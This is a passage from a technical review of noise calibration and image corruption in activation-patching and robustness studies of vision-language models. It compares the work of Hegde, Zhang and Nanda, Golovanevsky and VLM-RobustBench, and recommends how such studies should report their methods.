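| GILL | continuous embeddings | 10 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| Janus-Pro | continuous embeddings | 7 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
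| LLaVA-VQ, 16,384 codes | codebook, then projector | 2 | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| VILA-U | codebook, then projector | 1 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL | continuous embeddings | 0.5 | about 0.50 | 1.7 |
| UniTok | codebook, then learned embedder | 0.2 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| SEED-LLaMA | vocabulary shared with text | 0.033 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| Liquid | vocabulary shared with text | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Chameleon, Anole | vocabulary shared with text | 0.0063 | 0.48 | 1.8 |

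The largest σ is about 1,600 times the smallest. If Hegde and colleagues had used LLaVA-1.6's value of 0.5 on Chameleon, the cosine would have been about 0.007. Chameleon's value would have left LLaVA-1.6's embeddings almost unchanged.

Hegde and colleagues sort the models into three tiers, based on both σ and how each model is built. In "projector-amplified" models, such as VILA-U, a projector turns codebook entries into long vectors. "Continuous-projector" models, such as LLaVA-1.6, have no codebook. In "unified-vocabulary" models, such as Chameleon, visual tokens share a table with words and their vectors are about as short. The value of σ alone doesn't separate the tiers, since GILL and Janus-Pro have no codebook but need the most noise, and one quantized version of LLaVA has the same σ as LLaVA-1.6.

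A model's tier can decide whether it passes the test for the pathway, which has three conditions:

- Noise has to change the internal states by at least 40 percent of their clean length in the first eight layers, and again somewhere from layer 12 onward.
- The last token of the prompt has to pay enough attention to the image. The threshold is 15, summed over attention heads. Projector-amplified models have to reach it in layer 0 alone, unified-vocabulary models over the first eight layers combined.
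- In more than 80 percent of cases, noise has to move an embedding closer to another image's codebook entry than to its own.

Ten of the 25 models passed, including five that the researchers made by retraining LLaVA's projector. Liquid's result depends on its tier. The methods section lists it as projector-amplified, but the appendix puts it in the unified-vocabulary tier, which fits its σ of 0.01. Its attention to the image totals 19.19 over the first eight layers but is only 2.47 in layer 0, so it would fail if classified as projector-amplified.

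The uneven cosines may also have affected which models passed. UniTok failed because its internal states changed by only 0.347 in the early layers, just short of the required 0.4. But it also received the weakest noise relative to its embeddings, less than half as much as VILA-U. By the formula, UniTok would have needed a σ of about 0.3, not 0.2, to reach a cosine of 0.5, and the extra noise might have pushed it over the threshold. The results are also sensitive to the threshold itself, since lowering it to 0.35 would admit one more model and raising it to 0.45 would exclude one that passed.

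Some of the evidence for the pathway doesn't depend on σ. Hegde and colleagues trained two new projectors for LLaVA-1.6 on the same data, one with a codebook and one without. Switching off the attention output of layer 0 lowered the share of "yes" answers from 85.5 to 14.1 percent with the codebook and from 13.7 to 8.7 percent without it, though the second share was already low, which limited how far it could drop. In VILA-U, the same intervention lowered the share of objects named in captions that were hallucinated from 10.3 to 7.1 percent. The captions also became shorter, but this explains less than a third of the improvement.

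### Equal similarity, unequal damage

A fixed cosine makes the noise comparable in size, but it doesn't ensure that the models lose the same amount of information relevant to the answer. Hegde and colleagues' comparison of corruptions is good evidence of this. They tested four kinds of corruption on VILA-U and Chameleon and measured how far the internal states moved from the clean run.

Setting half of the visual tokens to zero changed the early layers more than Gaussian noise did. The peak rose from 0.93 with noise to 1.08 with zeroing in VILA-U, and from 0.64 to 2.25 in Chameleon. Blurring the photograph before encoding produced an early peak only in Chameleon, which the researchers attribute to VILA-U's image tokenizer being robust to blur. Shuffling the positions of the visual tokens was the largest of the four perturbations by magnitude, but it caused almost no divergence. The paper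 gives no figures for this test.

Attention can explain how both could be true. If the tokens of an image were unrelated to each other, permuting them would leave a cosine of about 0 between the old and new tokens at each position, which is a bigger change than noise at 0.5. But attention passes visual information to a text token as a weighted sum, which stays the same in any order as long as each visual token keeps its weight. The text token therefore receives almost the same content after the permutation.

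*Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B just before they entered the language model and found only minor drops in accuracy on four benchmarks. *TIVS* (2026) separates changes in token order from changes in token values, and reports that accuracy depends on the structure of a change as well as its magnitude.

Even ordinary noise can remove very different amounts of information at the same cosine, because a model can average over many tokens. Suppose the cow fills a quarter of the picture and, to simplify, every token that covers it holds the same vector. According to Bhutani and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 tokens per image and Mistral Small 3.1 receives 81 in their setup, so the cow covers about 144 tokens in LLaVA and 20 in Mistral. Averaging N tokens divides the variance of independent noise by N. If each token has a cosine of 0.5, the average over the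 cow has a cosine of 0.99 in LLaVA and 0.93 in Mistral. A detail that occupies one token, such as the number on the cow's ear tag, still has a cosine of 0.5 in both models.

Real tokens aren't identical and attention doesn't weight them equally, so the actual benefit will be smaller. Still, noise at a cosine of 0.5 may leave the color of a large animal easy to recover while hiding small text. Two models with the same cosine can also lose different amounts because one divides the image into more tokens.

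The average also hides differences between tokens. For two tokens of length 32 and 96, again with 4,096 entries each, a σ of about 1.56 gives an average cosine of 0.5, but the short token has a cosine of 0.31 and the long one 0.69. If the answer depends on the short token, the noise is much stronger than the average suggests. The three-standard-deviation rule has the same weakness whenever it applies one σ to tokens of different lengths.

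### What should a study report?

None of these rules is best for every purpose. Cosine calibration suits comparisons between models, especially when some of them answer poorly, while an accuracy target suits patching experiments that need a failure to repair. In either case, readers need enough information to reconstruct the noise and judge its effect:

- **The place of injection.** This includes whether the noise enters before or after the conversion to visual tokens, and which tokens receive it. The conversion can change the length of the vectors, so the same σ can be weak on one side of it and strong on the other.
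- **The formula.** Besides saying whether the noise is additive or multiplicative, a study should say whether every entry gets its own random number, which the BLIP paper left unclear.
- **σ relative to the embedding.** The ratio σ√d/n works for any model, and so does the cosine. Either should come with its spread over tokens and images.
- **The number of random draws.** Meng and colleagues used ten per text. One draw can be unusually harmful or harmless, so the variation between draws belongs next to the average.
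- **A full sweep.** It should start at zero noise and show raw accuracy or the probability of the correct answer, along with any recovery score. If the important layers change when σ is halved or doubled, readers should be able to see that.
- **Accuracy at the chosen value.** This should cover the same questions as the main experiment and appear beside the accuracy with clean images and with no image. If the noisy images still produce much better answers than no image at all, the noise has left useful evidence in place.

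## Do the findings survive a different kind of corruption?

Even with a well-chosen noise scale, a patching experiment only shows which clean states repair the effects of one kind of corruption, so the result may depend on the corruption as well as on the model. Palit and colleagues, for example, found that only the last layer of BLIP's question encoder had much effect, but noise was the only corruption they tried. Researchers could check such a finding by corrupting the image differently and seeing whether the same layers still have the most effect.

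### Adding noise or swapping a word

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two corruptions in text-only models. The first was the Gaussian noise used by Meng and colleagues, at three standard deviations. The second, symmetric token replacement, swaps the key words for similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". The swapped prompt is an ordinary sentence with its own answer, "Rome", whereas a noisy prompt is not an ordinary input and has no particular wrong answer tied to it.

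The two kinds of corruption gave different results on the same model. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of facts and restored the outputs of several neighboring feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL at once. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits the theory of Meng and colleagues that the model recalls facts in its early-middle layers. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with swapped words, which was hard to see. But noise doesn't always give the stronger peak. In GPT-J, swapping the numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave peaks up to four times as strong as noise did, and the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication.

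Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model out of distribution, meaning its internal states no longer resemble those it had in training. But patching assumes that the rest of the model still works and only lacks some information. If noise also breaks the components that would use a restored state, restoring it won't help, and the state will look unimportant.

The evidence comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved (units that work in parallel within a layer). "Name mover" heads attend from the last word to the correct name and copy it. On clean sentences, they give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", they attend to "John" in the same way. If noise is added to the second "John", they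 split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John".

The repair experiment is more convincing evidence than the split in attention that noise does more than remove information. Attention might well split between the two names if the model only lacked information about which one occurs twice. Zhang and Nanda restored the heads whose output largely determines what the name movers do. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, this brought the score back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise. If noise had only removed information, restoring the heads that carry it should have worked about as well in both cases.

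Noise also made a first-layer attention head look harmful. Earlier research had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name, but restoring it after noise lowered the score. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because first-layer heads read the noisy embeddings directly.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. In a small model that completes Python documentation, both corruptions identified the same two heads on all three measures, and earlier work had found that these heads move the answer into place. The methods agreed less on a task where GPT-2 small must name a year later than a given one. With Kullback–Leibler divergence as the measure, swapping identified four helpful heads, all known from earlier work, while noise identified seven, including only three of those four.

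The choice of word to corrupt can matter even more. When the second "John" was corrupted, no combination of method and measure found more than one of the three main name movers, but five of the six combinations found all three when the first "John" and "Mary" were corrupted instead.

The corruptions also differ in strength. The probability of "Mary" was 48 percent on clean sentences, 13 percent with noise and 3 percent after the swap, so comparing the two methods partly means comparing mild and severe damage. Slightly weaker noise might not have worked at all. Heimersheim and Nanda credit Zhang and Nanda with showing that the model can recover the right answer under slightly weaker noise, but Zhang and Nanda's 2023 paper always uses three standard deviations and reports no such test. The claim is consistent with the weak effect that Meng and colleagues got with one standard deviation.

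### A puppy or a goat on the grass

An experimenter can replace a word with a related word but can't do the same with a pixel, so Golovanevsky and colleagues swap the whole image. Their method, NOTICE, uses pairs of photographs that differ in one concept, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The question names both options, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" for another pair. The experimenter runs the model on the goat photograph, patches in one state from the puppy run, and measures the change in the probability of "puppy".

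The pairs come from three datasets with labels that make it possible to match images on everything but one concept:

| Dataset | Example of a difference | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | puppy or goat | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | modern or ancient building | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | happy or angry face | 66.1% | 79.3% |

The accuracies are low partly because answers had to match the key exactly, including capitalization and verb form. For BLIP, Golovanevsky and colleagues patched only questions that the model had answered correctly. They used 500 per dataset, and the correct option came first in half of them.

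On SVO-Probes, Gaussian noise highlighted only the last of BLIP's feed-forward layers, while the image pairs highlighted early and middle ones. The researchers also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make artificial pairs by painting a new object into the original photograph. For example, it turned a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. The resulting map closely resembled the one from the real pairs.

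Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable and that image pairs are the better tool. They cite Zhang and Nanda as showing that noise produces illusory results, but Zhang and Nanda make a weaker claim. Golovanevsky and colleagues' own comparison shows that the two corruptions give different results, but they need other evidence to show which one is right.

The painted images are the best of this evidence. Real pairs differ in background, so a layer might stand out because it responds to that difference. Painting over one object keeps most of the background, and the map hardly changed. The generator sometimes adds mistakes, such as extra fingers. But painting still swaps one concept for another, so it can't show that swapping is better than noise.

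Golovanevsky and colleagues also point out that the results from the image pairs agree with those from text swaps, in which they replaced both answer options in the question. Text swaps change the question rather than the image, so it isn't clear that the two maps should match. The match is also incomplete, since the text swaps emphasized somewhat earlier layers.

Their other argument is that many studies of language models have found the middle layers important. But one of the studies they cite, by Meng and colleagues, used Gaussian noise, and Zhang and Nanda saw its finding shrink when they swapped words instead. That finding is therefore weak evidence that swaps are more reliable than noise.

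The strength of the noise could also explain the difference. BLIP's later layers read the corrupted embeddings again, so very large noise can overwhelm a state restored in the middle of the network. A goat's embeddings are of normal size and might leave more of the restored state intact. Golovanevsky and colleagues give no noise scale for the comparison. If weaker noise also highlighted the middle layers, the difference would come from the amount of damage rather than its type.

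### Two corruptions, two questions

Both maps could also be correct. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching between two prompts traces only the difference between them. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal the components that distinguish the two people, but not a component that identifies the answer as a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

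The same applies to the puppy and the goat. Suppose, to simplify, that one internal state carries the information "there is an animal" and adds 3 to the raw scores of both "puppy" and "goat". Another carries the features of the particular animal and adds 2 to the right one. A third possible answer, "car", stays at 0. Noise removes both states' contributions, while the goat photograph changes only the second. The recovery fractions for "puppy" would be:

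| Restored state | After noise | After swapping in the goat |
|---|---|---|
| "There is an animal" | 0.29 | 0 |
| Features of the puppy | 0.84 | 1 |

The first state carries information from the image, which noise reveals. The swap gives it a score of zero because puppies and goats are both animals. This state is irrelevant to how BLIP tells puppies from goats, but a researcher who wants to find where any information from the image enters BLIP's computation would miss it by using only swaps.

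Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. If the score is the logit difference between "puppy" and "goat", the first state also scores zero after noise, because it raises both answers' logits equally. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason. Golovanevsky and colleagues used probabilities for their layer maps, so repeating the comparison with logit differences would help show how much of the gap is due to noise.

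A more direct test would use a model whose workings are already known, such as a small one built to combine image and text at a particular layer, and check which type of corruption reveals that layer. Without such a model, researchers could switch off BLIP's middle feed-forward layers on undamaged images. If the answers stayed the same, this would count against the map from the image pairs, although other layers might have compensated.

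### When three corruptions agree and still mislead

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, repeated one patching experiment with three corruptions. They wanted to know how visual information reaches the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. It could come directly from the image tokens or pass through the words of the question first.

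Salazar and colleagues replaced each photograph with random pixels, then restored the clean states of the question's words at every layer of the model, Qwen3-VL-4B. If the original photograph showed someone holding a banana and the question was "What is the person holding?", those states were the model's only source of information about the banana. The researchers repeated the test with plain black and plain white images.

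They also ran a version without any corrupted image, in which the model received another real one, say of someone holding a book, while the question's states still came from the banana run. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the restored states. All the images are natural ones:

| Task | Random pixels | Black image | White image | Another real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an object | 81.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 3.3 |
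| Relating two objects' positions | 94.9 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| Locating one object | 95.8 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 89.9 |

The first three columns show that the question's words hold enough visual information to answer, whichever corruption removes the image. The largest difference is in recognition, where random pixels did worse than a blank image, but the gap is 14 of 144 questions.

In the recognition results in the last column, where the image tokens showed a different object, the model nearly always named that object regardless of the restored states. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally recognizes objects directly from the image tokens and uses the question's words only as a fallback. For the relative positions of two objects, it relies on the words in both tests.

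Random pixels, all-black images and all-white images gave the same result because each leaves the image tokens without useful information, which forces the model onto the fallback route. Using all three shows that the result doesn't depend on the texture of the noise, but it can't show which route the model takes when it has a real image.

In their discussion of patching, Heimersheim and Nanda compare such backups to an OR gate, which turns on if either input is on. Restoring either route in a corrupted run brings back the answer, so each looks important, but blocking only one in a clean run changes little, so each looks unimportant. Salazar and colleagues saw the second effect. When they stopped the last token from attending to the image tokens at any layer, recognition accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points. When they stopped the question's words from attending to the image, recognition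 accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, while accuracy on the relative positions of objects fell by 34.9 points.

The test with a second real image also has a weakness. Each state is normal on its own, but no single photograph would produce question states that encode a banana and image tokens that encode a book. The result shows which source determines the answer when the two conflict, but the model may combine them somewhat differently when they agree. Still, the test is better evidence about normal use than one with a blank image, because both routes carry usable information.

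The result also depended on whether the prompt listed the possible answers. When it did, restoring the question's words began to affect recognition, even with a second real image. Paraphrasing the question without listing options did not have this effect. Golovanevsky and colleagues always name both options, while Palit and colleagues asked open questions about color. BLIP may not behave like Qwen3-VL, but the questions could explain part of the disagreement between the two groups' maps. Bhutani and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from MMBench, so the layers at which they found that restoring image tokens stopped working may also depend on the question format.

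### A near-zero result under noise and blur

*Where To Look?* instead tests whether the image regions that most affect a model's output cover the object named in the text, as they should if the model uses the right part of the picture. The paper patches image encoder states one at a time and measures the correlation between each state's recovery fraction and its overlap with a box around the object. For CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match, the correlation was only 0.062 over 100 samples.

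The paper then repeats the test on six larger models with two corruptions: blur, and noise of the kind used in diffusion image generators. Here are the correlations and the average recovery fractions of the strongest tokens:

| Model | Correlation, noise | Correlation, blur | Strongest token, noise | Strongest token, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
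| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| InternVL-2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SmolVLM (one run) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | −0.49 |

The correlation stays close to zero in every case, although its sign changes for LLaVA-NeXT. The size of the strongest effects is less stable. LLaVA-1.5 has the most influential token under noise, while Qwen-2.5 does under blur. Some of this difference is chance, since the results for both models varied a lot between runs with noise (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.38).

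A correlation near zero is easier to reproduce than a strong one, because random error in either quantity pulls the correlation toward zero. Two maps of unstable recovery fractions could therefore both show no relationship with the object's location, even if a perfect measurement would show one. Knowing whether the same tokens score highly under noise and blur would help, but the paper doesn't report this.

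The overlap measure adds to the problem. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. The paper presents a CLIP token with a recovery fraction of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as an example of an influential token with little connection to the object, but that patch could lie inside the box. Other highly ranked tokens had no overlap at all, which is better evidence for the paper's claim. The share of each patch that falls inside the box would be a clearer measure.

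### Which claims need a second corruption?

One type of corruption is enough to show that certain states hold enough information to produce an answer, because a single successful repair demonstrates it. For example, random pixels alone would have shown that the question's words in Qwen3-VL can carry the identity of an object. A claim about robustness to a specific corruption, such as blur, also requires testing only that corruption.

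A claim that a layer doesn't matter does need a second experiment with a different corruption, because the noise may have disrupted the components that would have used the restored state. A ranking of layers or heads needs one too, because Zhang and Nanda's rankings changed so much with the corruption. The two experiments should use the same questions and the same measure, and the corruptions should lower the score by a similar amount. Researchers should also report how closely the two sets of effects correlate, since heat maps can look alike even when the effects of individual components differ.

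Claims about how a model normally works require a second corruption with a different weakness. After noise, a black image adds little, while a real image that supports another answer tests whether the restored states still outweigh the evidence for that answer. An intervention on undamaged images is even better. Liu, Zhong and colleagues found their hallucination pathway using noise, then reduced hallucinations on clean images by scaling down the pathway's components, so their evidence doesn't come from noise alone. BLIP's late-layer result has no comparable support, and the image pairs point to other layers, so it is safer to treat it as a finding about BLIP under heavy noise than as evidence of where BLIP normally combines the image with the question.

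## How do answers change when the pixels are corrupted?

Corrupting an image's pixels keeps the input closer to something a camera could record than adding noise to its embeddings does. It also works on closed models, whose embeddings outside researchers can't access.

### Building a corruption benchmark

A corruption benchmark starts with images, questions and correct answers. Researchers damage the images in many ways and ask the model the same questions again. Most types of damage have several severity levels, each set by a parameter such as the radius of a blur. Levels are only comparable within a type, so level 3 fog may be much more harmful than level 3 blur.

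The test design comes from image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs at five severity levels each, giving 75 versions of the set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Researchers aren't supposed to train on them, because the benchmark tests how classifiers handle corruptions they haven't seen.

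To compare corruptions of different difficulty, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five severity levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. Better accuracy on clean images also lowers this corruption error, so they report a relative version that first subtracts each network's clean error. From AlexNet to the newer ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5 to 23.9 percent and the mean corruption error from 100 to 76.7, but the relative measure hardly changed because corruption raised both networks' error rates by about the same amount.

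*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to question answering. It used 3,000 photographs and 16,000 questions from VQA v2, and applied 14 corruptions to the photographs at five levels each to produce 210,000 corrupted images. BLIP's accuracy fell from 78.2 percent on clean images to an average of 71.0 percent on corrupted ones, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell from 78.3 to 71.8 percent. Shot noise, which imitates the grain in photographs taken in weak light, removed 24 percent of the six models' clean accuracy, and zoom blur removed 22 percent, but changes in brightness removed only 7 percent.

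PNP, which writes captions for the image and answers from those, appeared far more fragile than the other models. Its accuracy fell from 64.8 to 44.6 percent. The drop was similar for all 14 corruptions, which left accuracy between 41.8 and 46.0 percent, so even the mildest lowered it by almost 19 points. The other models' losses varied much more with the corruption. PNP's uniform drop could come from some difference between its clean and corrupted runs other than the corruption itself.

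Researchers still use the ImageNet-C recipe. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) applies 20 corruptions of this kind, including one that removes the image completely.

### 133 ways to damage a picture

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 49 types of corruption. Of these, 42 have low, medium and high severities, and the other seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings.

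Saxena and colleagues drew 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, mostly about things visible in the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which are university-level and have up to ten options. The main results cover nine models that answer directly with a letter. The paper reports separate results for two versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering.

On MMBench, low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points. This corruption imitates frosted glass by swapping nearby pixels and blurring the result, and at the low setting a person can still easily recognize the scene. Darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness looks much worse but lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. The exact figure for darkening is doubtful, though glass blur is more harmful either way. The paper's breakdown by model family gives an average loss of 3.99 points for the three Qwen3-VL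 models, so the other six would have to average only about 0.4.

These are the losses on MMBench, in percentage points, for some of the high-severity corruptions:

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
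| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Upsampling had the largest effect in every model, up to 34 points in Molmo2-8B. High-severity JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one point. The model families differed much more under shot noise and pixelation than under upsampling.

Saxena and colleagues attribute the losses from upsampling to interpolation, which computes new pixels from their neighbors. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for downsampling. Shrinking a picture to 15 percent of its width and height discards about 98 percent of its pixels, yet the loss was only 5 to 10 points. Enlarging a picture to six times its width and height discards nothing. If the enlarged pictures were then cropped to their original size, however, only 1/36 of each scene would remain, and a loss of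 30 points would be unsurprising. The paper lists the scale factor and the interpolation but doesn't specify whether the pictures were cropped.

The on/off corruptions also lowered scores substantially. On MMBench, flipping the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colors by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. On MMMU-Pro, the drops were 4.2, 1.4 and 3.6 points, respectively.

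Some of these losses may occur because the answer key stays the same when the picture changes. Mirroring moves a man from the left of a car to its right, and inverting the colors turns a brown cow light blue. A model that describes the altered picture correctly is marked wrong on questions about these details, so a fair test would leave out questions whose correct answer depends on the altered property.

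### Why would glass blur do more harm than darkness?

Saxena and colleagues suggest that a corruption's effect depends on how it changes the image patches. An image encoder learns what typical patches look like. Glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange the contents of each patch, so its embedding may no longer match the patterns the encoder learned. Darkening and compression change the pixel values but leave edges and shapes in place.

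This hypothesis fits the ranking of many corruptions, but Saxena and colleagues didn't measure the embeddings or change the patches to test it. The models' familiarity with some corruptions could also explain much of the ranking. Most photographs on the web are JPEG files and many are dark, so the training data probably included both, but rarely elastic distortion. Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring how far each corruption moves the embeddings and checking whether that distance predicts the loss of accuracy better than visible severity does.

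Averaging across pixels may also protect models against some kinds of noise. In VLM-RobustBench, high-severity Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The noise is drawn independently for each pixel, so it shifts the average brightness of a 16-by-16 patch by only about 0.10/√256, or 0.006. Averaging doesn't undo a distortion that moves an object's edge into the next patch.

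### From noisy pixels to noisy embeddings

Noise on the pixels doesn't arrive at the embeddings as the kind of noise that experimenters add there directly. For a small disturbance δ of the image x, the encoder E gives approximately

E(x + δ) ≈ E(x) + Jδ

where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each number in the embeddings to each pixel. If the pixel noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the embedding noise has covariance σ²JJᵀ. It is therefore stronger in some directions than in others, and neighboring patches can receive related errors because the encoder mixes their information. J also depends on the image. Independent noise on the embeddings has none of these properties, so the two kinds of noise can affect answers differently even when they change the embeddings by the same amount.

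The approximation fails when a small change pushes the model over a threshold. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues studied an extreme case in *Mind the Spike* (September 2026). In some vision-language models, a few numbers in one visual token suddenly become enormous partway through the language model. The researchers count a value as a spike if it is at least 1,000 times the median size in its layer and at least 100 in absolute terms.

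Ten of their 25 models formed such spikes on clean photographs, in 1.7 to 100 percent of the images depending on the model. In each of these ten models, a single layer creates the spikes. If a token's internal state points far enough in a particular direction when it enters that layer, the layer raises the affected value from the tens to the thousands, and the value stays there until the last layers. A slight change in the state's direction can therefore determine whether a spike forms.

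To test how stable the spikes were, Ngnawé and colleagues ran each of the ten models on 200 yes/no questions with six common image corruptions, for a total of 12,000 corrupted runs. Corruption produced a spike where the clean image had none in 3,152 runs and removed one in 476. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of images with a spike rose from 9 percent to an average of 53 percent. When both the clean and corrupted versions of an image produced a spike, it often moved to a different token.

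The answers were much more stable. Depending on the model and corruption, 73.5 to 96.5 percent of the yes/no answers stayed the same. Ngnawé and colleagues also prevented spikes from forming by removing the triggering direction from the visual tokens. In eight of the ten models, 1,599 of 1,600 answers about clean images stayed the same. On corrupted images, accuracy stayed within 4 points of the unmodified model's in all ten. Spikes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the accuracy that models lose to corruption.

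A spike in one of the numbers that make up a token's internal state can distort measurements of how much an image has changed inside the model. Suppose the state has length 100 and corruption adds 10,000 to one number. The cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted states falls to about 0.01, as if almost nothing of the original remained, even though every other number is identical. Hegde and colleagues used the size of such internal changes to test for a visual pathway, so a spike could help a model pass without any comparable loss of visual information. Reporting the change with and without the largest numbers would reveal this.

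Spikes form inside the language model, so they don't show how much pixel noise changes the encoder's output. But they are a clear example of later layers amplifying a small pixel change, and adding a fixed amount of noise to the embeddings wouldn't necessarily reproduce this effect.

### How much of the image's benefit is lost?

A loss of 7 points is minor for a model that gains 50 points from seeing the image. It is total for a model that gains only 7. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the visual gain, the difference between accuracy with clean images and accuracy with none:

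relative corruption error = (accuracy with clean images − accuracy with corrupted images) / visual gain

(Despite the similar name, this isn't the relative measure from ImageNet-C, which divides by AlexNet's losses.) The visual gain averages 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models can answer more of what they get right from the text alone. Here are the largest losses for Qwen3-VL-4B, with accuracies in percent:

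| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| No image | 40.2 | 24.4 |
| Visual gain | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Worst corruption | 62.1 | 24.1 |
| Loss from the worst corruption | 26.3 | 7.4 |
| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

On MMBench, the worst corruption removed a little over half of the benefit of having an image. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse with the most harmful corruption than with no image, though by only 0.3 points. Saxena and colleagues describe such corruptions as "truly adversarial", although nobody searched for them as an attacker would.

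That is well within the sampling error. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1 point on MMBench and 2 on MMMU-Pro for the clean accuracies in the table. The visual gain is the difference between two accuracies, so it carries the error of both. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the MMMU-Pro gain of 7.1 points would run from about 1.7 to 12.5. With the loss fixed at 7.4, the relative corruption error could be anywhere from about 60 to more than 400 percent. For MMBench, the same calculation gives only 50 to 59 percent, because the gain is much larger than its error.

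The runs aren't independent, though, since the model answers the same questions each time, and this can make comparisons more precise. If corruption turns a share h of the answers from right to wrong and a share g from wrong to right, the standard error of the loss is

√((h + g − (h − g)²) / n)

For low-severity corruptions on MMBench, h averages 1.79 percent and g averages 1.05 percent, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 points. Treating the runs as independent would give about 1.5 points. The paper doesn't report how many individual answers changed when the image was missing, so readers can't calculate the paired error of the visual gain.

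The MMMU-Pro sample may also be smaller than 532. No number of correct answers out of 532 gives 31.5 percent, because 167 gives 31.4 and 168 gives 31.6. All nine clean accuracies fit a sample of 324. With that sample size, the standard error for Qwen3-VL-4B would rise to 2.6 points. The loss of 7.4 points would correspond to 24 answers and the gain of 7.1 to 23, so the ratio would be above 100 percent because of a difference of one answer.

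Small gains also distort comparisons between models. Averaged over all 133 settings, Gemma-3-12B lost about 2.6 points on MMMU-Pro, while InternVL3.5-4B lost about 3.5 on MMBench. Yet Gemma's relative corruption error was about three times as high, at 24.2 percent compared with 7.7 percent.

ImageNet-C's corruption error avoids dividing by the visual gain, but it also depends on clean accuracy. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, Qwen3-VL-30B had a corruption error of 62.9 percent on MMBench, the best of the nine models. But its error rate on clean images was 9.3 percent against Gemma's 14.7, a ratio of 63 percent, so almost all of its advantage existed before any corruption. Studies should therefore report the clean, corrupted and no-image accuracies next to any ratio.

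### Can more damage really help?

Saxena and colleagues report that accuracy did not consistently fall as severity rose in 30.2 percent of model-corruption pairs on MMBench and 56.1 percent on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these exceptions to the expected pattern reflect how the models really behave, because the random seeds are fixed and a repeated run would give the same result.

Fixed seeds make the experiment repeatable, but they don't remove sampling error. Another set of questions or another draw of the noise could put the three severity levels in a different order. Many low-severity corruptions lower the score by less than one point, and medium severity often lowers it only slightly more, so a few answers can decide the order. If severity made no difference and the losses were never tied, chance would break the expected order in five cases out of six. MMMU-Pro has smaller losses and fewer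 questions, so it would probably have more violations even if both benchmarks followed the same rule.

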